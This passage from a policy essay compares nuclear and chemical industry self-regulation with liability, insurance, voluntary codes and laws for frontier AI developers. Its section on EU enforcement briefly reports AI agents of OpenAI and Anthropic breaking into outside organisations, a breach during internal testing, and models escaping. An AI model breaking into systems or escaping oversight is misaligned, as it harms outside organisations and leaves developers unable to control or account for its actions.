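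INPO's inspectors visited each plant about every 17 months in 1991 and about every 24 months by 2010. Teams of about 20 people, some on loan from other operators, stayed for five or six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal. INPO then graded every plant at a conference of utility chief executives, where an executive with a bad grade had to face the other executives, who would suffer from an accident at his plant. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of one large utility said the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

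The public doesn't see INPO's inspection reports. INPO told GAO that publishing them would make utilities defensive, so that they would aim to meet the rules instead of exceeding them. But secrecy also limited what the public learned from the NRC, which decided about 12 times over two years not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

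One company outside the utilities does see the reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, provides essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019). Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections influence the premium. A bad inspection can therefore cost an operator money as well as embarrass it.

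The NRC can also revoke an operator's licence. According to Trout, INPO once brought about the removal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information about the company to the NRC. INPO could not dismiss them itself, but it could involve a regulator that the owner had to obey.

### How much credit INPO deserves

US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and over 90 percent in the three years before Claims Journal's 2010 article. The NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The other five were in the second-highest of five categories, and the NRC expected them to resolve one or two items of low safety significance.

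These figures can't isolate INPO's contribution, because every US nuclear utility joined and there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor that runs more often sells more electricity. INPO's Jeff Place says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' teams "deserve the bulk of the credit".

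The stronger argument for INPO is that it changed the consequences operators faced for carelessness. Trout considers it an unusually effective example of self-regulation, but he cites research suggesting that it works only while the industry fears stricter regulation. The NRC is now revising its inspection programme to "reduce unnecessary burdens". If the research is right, weaker regulation could also make INPO less effective.

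### Chemical makers without inspectors

The US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, following a Canadian programme of the same name. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. For more than a decade, the association required no outside audits and set no explicit penalties for members that failed to follow the codes.

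Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

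Members could therefore free-ride on the programme's good reputation. But King and Lenox measured only pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied both pollution and accidents between 1988 and 2001, using methods meant to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent but cut accidents by about 70 percent, or three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

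The difference fits the condition in the first section. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, so the company suffers much of the harm. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If this explanation is right, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest and did little to reduce harm to outsiders.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This makes it harder for a company to join and do nothing. But an auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for reducing emissions even if its emissions hardly fall. These studies end before the requirement took effect, so they don't show whether certification solved the problem.

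### Paying for another operator's accident

US nuclear operators are also liable for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys commercial liability insurance for its own site. Since Congress amended the act in 1975, every operator in the country has to contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The maximum contribution was about $158 million per reactor after the 2023 adjustment for inflation, so 95 reactors could supply about $15 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

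Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this arrangement produced INPO, because Three Mile Island made operators realise that they insured one another. The timing suggests that shared liability wasn't enough by itself, perhaps because operators could easily ignore a payment they might never have to make. They had been liable for one another's accidents for four years before the meltdown without setting up an inspection body. Trout notes that they set one up only after a disaster, and once they had begun paying premiums in advance.

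### Shared liability for AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is.

Suppose one of four developers might cause an accident that does $80 billion in damage, but could pay only $20 billion. Its three rivals would split the other $60 billion equally. The table shows who bears the expected cost of each percentage point of accident risk.

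| Who bears the cost | Ordinary liability | Shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer responsible | $200 million | $200 million |
| Each of its three rivals | nothing | $200 million |
| Victims | $600 million | nothing |

The developer's own incentive doesn't change. If better monitoring would cost $500 million and remove one percentage point of risk, the developer would still save only $200 million, so it won't buy it. But its rivals would now save $600 million between them, which gives them a reason to insist on the monitoring or help pay for it. Friedman expects them to share safety tools and agree on outside audits for the same reason.

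Each rival would prefer that the other two pay for inspectors. Inspectors would cost $250 million and save each rival $200 million, so no rival would hire them alone, even though the three together would gain. Shared liability therefore creates a smaller collective-action problem among the monitors, which a jointly funded inspector like INPO could solve.

Developers might also take more risks if others pay part of the bill, which insurers call moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, which is why that developer's share in the example stays at $200 million. He would consider exceptions for a developer whose collapse might itself be dangerous, such as one close to a safety breakthrough, but every large developer would probably claim to qualify.

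The formula for dividing the bill is another weak point. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on its compute, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size much more than its carefulness, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before.

Some disasters would also cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Rivals owe nothing until a court holds the first developer liable, and courts have only begun to consider such claims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits in August alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm.

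The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, proposes a different kind of shared liability. It would authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. This would give a developer a reason to watch the businesses that build on its model, but no new reason to watch a rival that had no part in the product.

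### An insurance requirement

Trout proposes that developers pay in advance, as nuclear operators do. His proposed law would require a few frontier developers to insure themselves for at least about $2 billion against specific catastrophes, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance start-up mentioned earlier, though he says it didn't fund the research.

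A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Otherwise the largest companies would insure themselves, and no outsider would check their precautions. Trout also warns against a broad requirement with limits of about $100 million. Insurers would then compete for many small policies and wait for claims to learn about the risk, which is a poor way to learn about catastrophes.

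Insurers are unlikely to offer the larger cover willingly. Trout expects, based on conversations with them, that a few might insure a developer for a few hundred million dollars and charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool run by commercial insurers if they don't.

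A $2 billion policy would cover only 2.5 percent of the $80 billion accident in the shared-liability example, so most of the benefit would have to come from the precautions the insurer required of developers. A mutual insurer has a direct reason to require them, because its owners pay for each other's claims. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout notes that commercial insurers already covered nuclear operators' liability before Three Mile Island, and the accident happened anyway. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many accidents those insurers prevented.

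Critics doubt anyone can price the risk. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who point out that cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Trout replies that an insurer can still refuse cover to a developer without certain safeguards. Even a crude premium based on size would make it more expensive to deploy risky systems widely.

According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, those rates mean one accident every four years and one every 200 years. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. But insurers have done badly with dangers they hadn't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial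 policies at no extra charge.

Private oversight might also discourage governments from building their own expertise. INPO's history partly supports this worry. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. However, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's inspections for its own in 1991.

### When a voluntary code spreads

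Most AI codes have neither an insurer nor a regulator backing them. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models when people follow such a code anyway. Each member of a group of *N* starts with the same endowment, and following the code costs a fraction *c* of it. If enough members follow the code, nobody loses anything else. Otherwise, with probability *r*, every member loses a fraction *m*. This resembles the game in which six players had to fill a common account to avoid a disaster.

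A member who follows the code always pays *c*, and gains from doing so only if the group would otherwise have fallen one short. Following the code therefore pays when

*c* < *rm* × (chance that exactly one more member is needed)

Suppose half of each group must comply, and failure costs members half their endowment on average, so *rm* is 0.5. The table shows the highest cost, as a share of the endowment, at which complying is worthwhile.

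| Group size | Members who must comply | If each other member is 50% likely to comply | If each is 10% likely to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 3 | 19% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 9% | less than 0.01% |

In a group of two, one careful member is enough, so each is better off complying when the other probably won't. In a group of 20, one member's choice rarely decides the outcome, so if few members follow a code, the rest won't start unless complying requires almost no sacrifice.

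LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of 100 in which people tend to copy those who do better. Smaller groups, lower costs and a larger perceived loss all help the code spread. They recommend starting with small independent groups, such as single laboratories, and letting others copy the successful ones. They also advise against combining many rules in one code. A company that decides on each of five rules independently, with an 80 percent chance of accepting each, has only a 33 percent chance of accepting all five.

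The model uses the loss that people expect, whether or not they are right. This may explain why nuclear operators acted when they did. Three Mile Island gave them a much better idea of how much they would lose in an accident, though it made their own reactors no more dangerous.

Smaller groups make it easier to start a code, but the advice to form them applies less well to catastrophes. In the model, a group that fails harms only its own members. If 20 developers formed ten pairs, each pair would be safe as long as one member complied, but a real disaster caused by one pair could harm all 20 developers and everyone else. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that anyone who promises to comply does so, but Responsible Care's pollution record gives reason to doubt that.

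### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest thing AI developers have to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Six members is a promising size for a voluntary code, but the group was small partly because it left out companies that share the risks, such as xAI and the Chinese developers.

The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing severe risks, and has helped fund outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. INPO similarly warns the nuclear industry about faults at individual plants. Sharing such information can help every member without any of them having to slow down.

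However, the agreement covers only what companies choose to tell one another. It provides for no inspectors, grades or penalties, so a member that hides an embarrassing failure has little to fear from the others. Outsiders can't easily judge how much members share, because the exchanges are private. INPO's reports are private too, but its inspectors collect the facts themselves, and the NRC can read what they find. Trout sees the Forum as a possible beginning but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

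AI developers would find it difficult to copy INPO's methods. In 1979 most US nuclear utilities were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so an engineer from another utility could inspect a plant without taking customers from it. An OpenAI engineer who spent five weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that OpenAI could use. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid part of this problem. They could inspect every member by the same method and give the results to all the chief executives, with the technical secrets removed. The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

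Even if the Forum graded its members, it would need a way to penalize one that ignored a bad grade. A nuclear operator expelled from INPO would lose access to NEIL's insurance and attract the NRC's attention, but a developer expelled from the Forum could still train models, buy whatever insurance is available and sell to the same customers.

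## Laws that set the same minimum for every developer

A company can leave the Frontier Model Forum, but it can't opt out of a law that covers everyone selling in the same market. Such a law can help developers that want to be more careful than competition allows.

Suppose a developer wants to test its next model for two extra months. The tests would cost $50 million and cut its own expected losses from accidents by $100 million, but rivals that launched first would take $200 million in profit from it.

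| Who does the extra tests | Result for the careful developer |
|---|---|
| Only the careful developer | −$150 million |
| Every developer, because a law requires it | +$50 million |
| Every developer except one rival, which takes half of the profit at stake | −$50 million |

A law that requires every developer to run the same tests removes the head start that rivals would get by skipping them, so a developer can run the tests it already wanted to run without falling behind. But if an important rival is exempt, the developer loses money by complying and has a reason to oppose the law. The law also achieves little if it requires only the tests that developers already run, or if breaking it is cheaper than obeying it.

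### Whom the laws bind

By December 2026 the European Union and three US states had passed laws that set the same minimum for every developer. The lawyer Jonathan Tam summarises the state laws and adds that Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
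| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Those above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's audit law | Large frontier developers | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year | 2028 |

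The EU's law applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are above the threshold for the heaviest duties.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code contains 12 commitments, 10 of them in a chapter on safety and security that applies only to the largest models. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

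A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. According to the Commission's guidelines, it should also expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Disclosure and limits on conduct

California's act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A large developer chooses its own limits, publishes them in a safety framework and must then follow them. If it makes a major change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

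A company's published limit is more believable when the state can punish the company for ignoring it. But that threat also gives the company a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely. Vague wording leaves room for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could probably use its clause about careless rivals without breaking California's law, because the clause is part of its framework.

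New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach. Illinois's auditors should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own rules, but like the auditors who certify chemical companies, they may find that a company fully complies with procedures that are themselves weak.

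The EU's law goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to reduce severe risks as well as describe them. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, says developers must also have outside experts test very capable models. Under the code, a developer may not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, but the developer largely decides for itself what counts as acceptable.

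The Commission can also make a developer's voluntary commitments legally binding. If it obtained the same commitment from every large developer, it could create a common rule without an agreement between competitors that antitrust law might forbid. So far, none of the four laws limits how fast a company may improve its models.

### What a breach costs

The EU can fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The article applies the same 3 percent limit to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 percent for those breaches.

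For a large company, 3 percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue:

0.03 × 365 = 10.95

If a company that breaks the rules has a one-in-three chance of paying the maximum fine, its expected cost is under four days of revenue. Suppose that skipping some tests lets it launch a month early and earn extra profit equal to 15 percent of a month's revenue, or 4.5 days of revenue. The company then gains more from breaking the rules than it expects to pay. The chance of the maximum fine would have to be above 41 percent to deter it.

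The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The table assumes the company earns a quarter of its revenue there. For comparison, the table includes California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, for a company that earns $10 billion a year.

| Penalty | Revenue lost or paid | Expected cost at a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | 11 days | 3.7 days |
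| Six months off the EU market | 46 days | 15 days |
| A year off the EU market | 91 days | 30 days |
| One maximum fine in California | 53 minutes | 18 minutes |

In about six weeks off the EU market, this company would lose revenue equal to the maximum fine. Its profit would fall by less at first, because it would not be paying to serve its European customers. But some of those customers would move to rivals and might not come back, which makes the threat of losing market access especially serious when developers are competing closely.

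The threat works only if the company expects the Commission to use it. Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that depend on it, so the Commission might hesitate. If a company ignored the order, the Commission could fine it, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists this breach under the same 3 percent limit. A company might find it cheaper to defy the order than to obey it, although few companies with offices and contracts in Europe would want that dispute with the Commission.

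The state fines by themselves are too small to matter much to a large developer. New York's maximum rises from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations, which is less than three hours of revenue for the company in the table. Fines for several violations would add up, and an official finding that a company had lied about safety could drive away customers or help someone who sued it.

### The first months of enforcement

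The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. In some of the requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

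In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

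The Commission sent the two companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

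Virkkunen said such requests were the usual first step and that investigations could follow. She also said that several US states were investigating. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges EU leaders to use all their powers, including fines and withdrawals. It also asks the EU to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

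Verifying compliance requires staff. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A larger staff could raise the chance of catching a breach, and the expected cost of a breach to a developer depends as much on that chance as on the size of the fine.

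### Accidents during testing

The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test. Some lawyers disagree with the Commission that the Act covers such accidents, arguing that it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

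Even if courts accept the official's view, a developer would be penalized for careless testing only when something went wrong. If careless testing leads to an escape one time in ten, and an escape brings the maximum fine one time in three, the expected fine is about nine hours of revenue. It would be almost four days of revenue if the Commission could fine the careless testing itself and did so one time in three.

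California's act covers more of what happens inside a company. A large developer's framework has to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The state could therefore in principle act before anything escaped if a developer ignored its precautions, although the developer still writes those precautions itself.

### Whether the laws have changed behaviour

The clearest evidence so far concerns what developers disclose. The duty to publish a summary of training data took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring it. At the end of that year, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some may have had only older models, which generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Still, many companies seem to have treated the duty as optional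 while it carried no fine. How many of them now publish summaries will be a better test of whether the fines work.

The prospect of enforcement may also have helped the Commission get access to models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before its enforcement powers took effect, though OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to do so, such as winning European customers for its security products. Anthropic had not yet given EU institutions access to its Mythos model, and a Commission spokesperson said the new powers would ensure access if needed.

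In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. This is weaker evidence of the laws' effect because California's act had not yet taken effect and several companies had frameworks long before it. Legislators also based parts of the laws on those frameworks. A developer that already followed its own framework may have had little to change, though the law makes it harder to stop following it.

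The pauses in the summer of 2026 are not good evidence either, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited the law as a reason. The EU's earlier experience with social media suggests that developers may take the rules more seriously as they see the Commission use them. Christoph notes that platforms changed their approach to the Digital Services Act after the Commission began proceedings, even though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

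### The cost to small developers

Complying with a law often costs a small company almost as much as a large one. If lawyers, tests and reports cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 20 percent. Such a law could protect large companies from competition even if it made AI safer.

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, argues that differing state rules make this worse. He warns that some small businesses could withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about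 how much faster companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The objection applies less to laws about frontier models, because the California and New York thresholds exempt most small developers. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell has almost no revenue, however capable its models are. California places some lighter duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but doesn't require them to publish a safety framework.

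In the EU, even small providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Fines could also take a larger share of a small provider's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million limit is 30 percent of turnover, ten times the share that a large company can lose. The Commission may choose a much smaller fine, but a cautious investor would have to consider the maximum.

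### A federal floor or ceiling

At the beginning of December, no federal statute overrode the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override them were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. The executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

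The White House has also pressured state legislators. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with thresholds like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

In Congress, the most relevant proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have barred states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The federal minimum would therefore also have been a maximum, and states could not have strengthened it if it was too weak.

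On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set only a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would address the kind of acceleration that worries Amodei, although audits alone would not slow it.

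Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session starts in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but not by the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.
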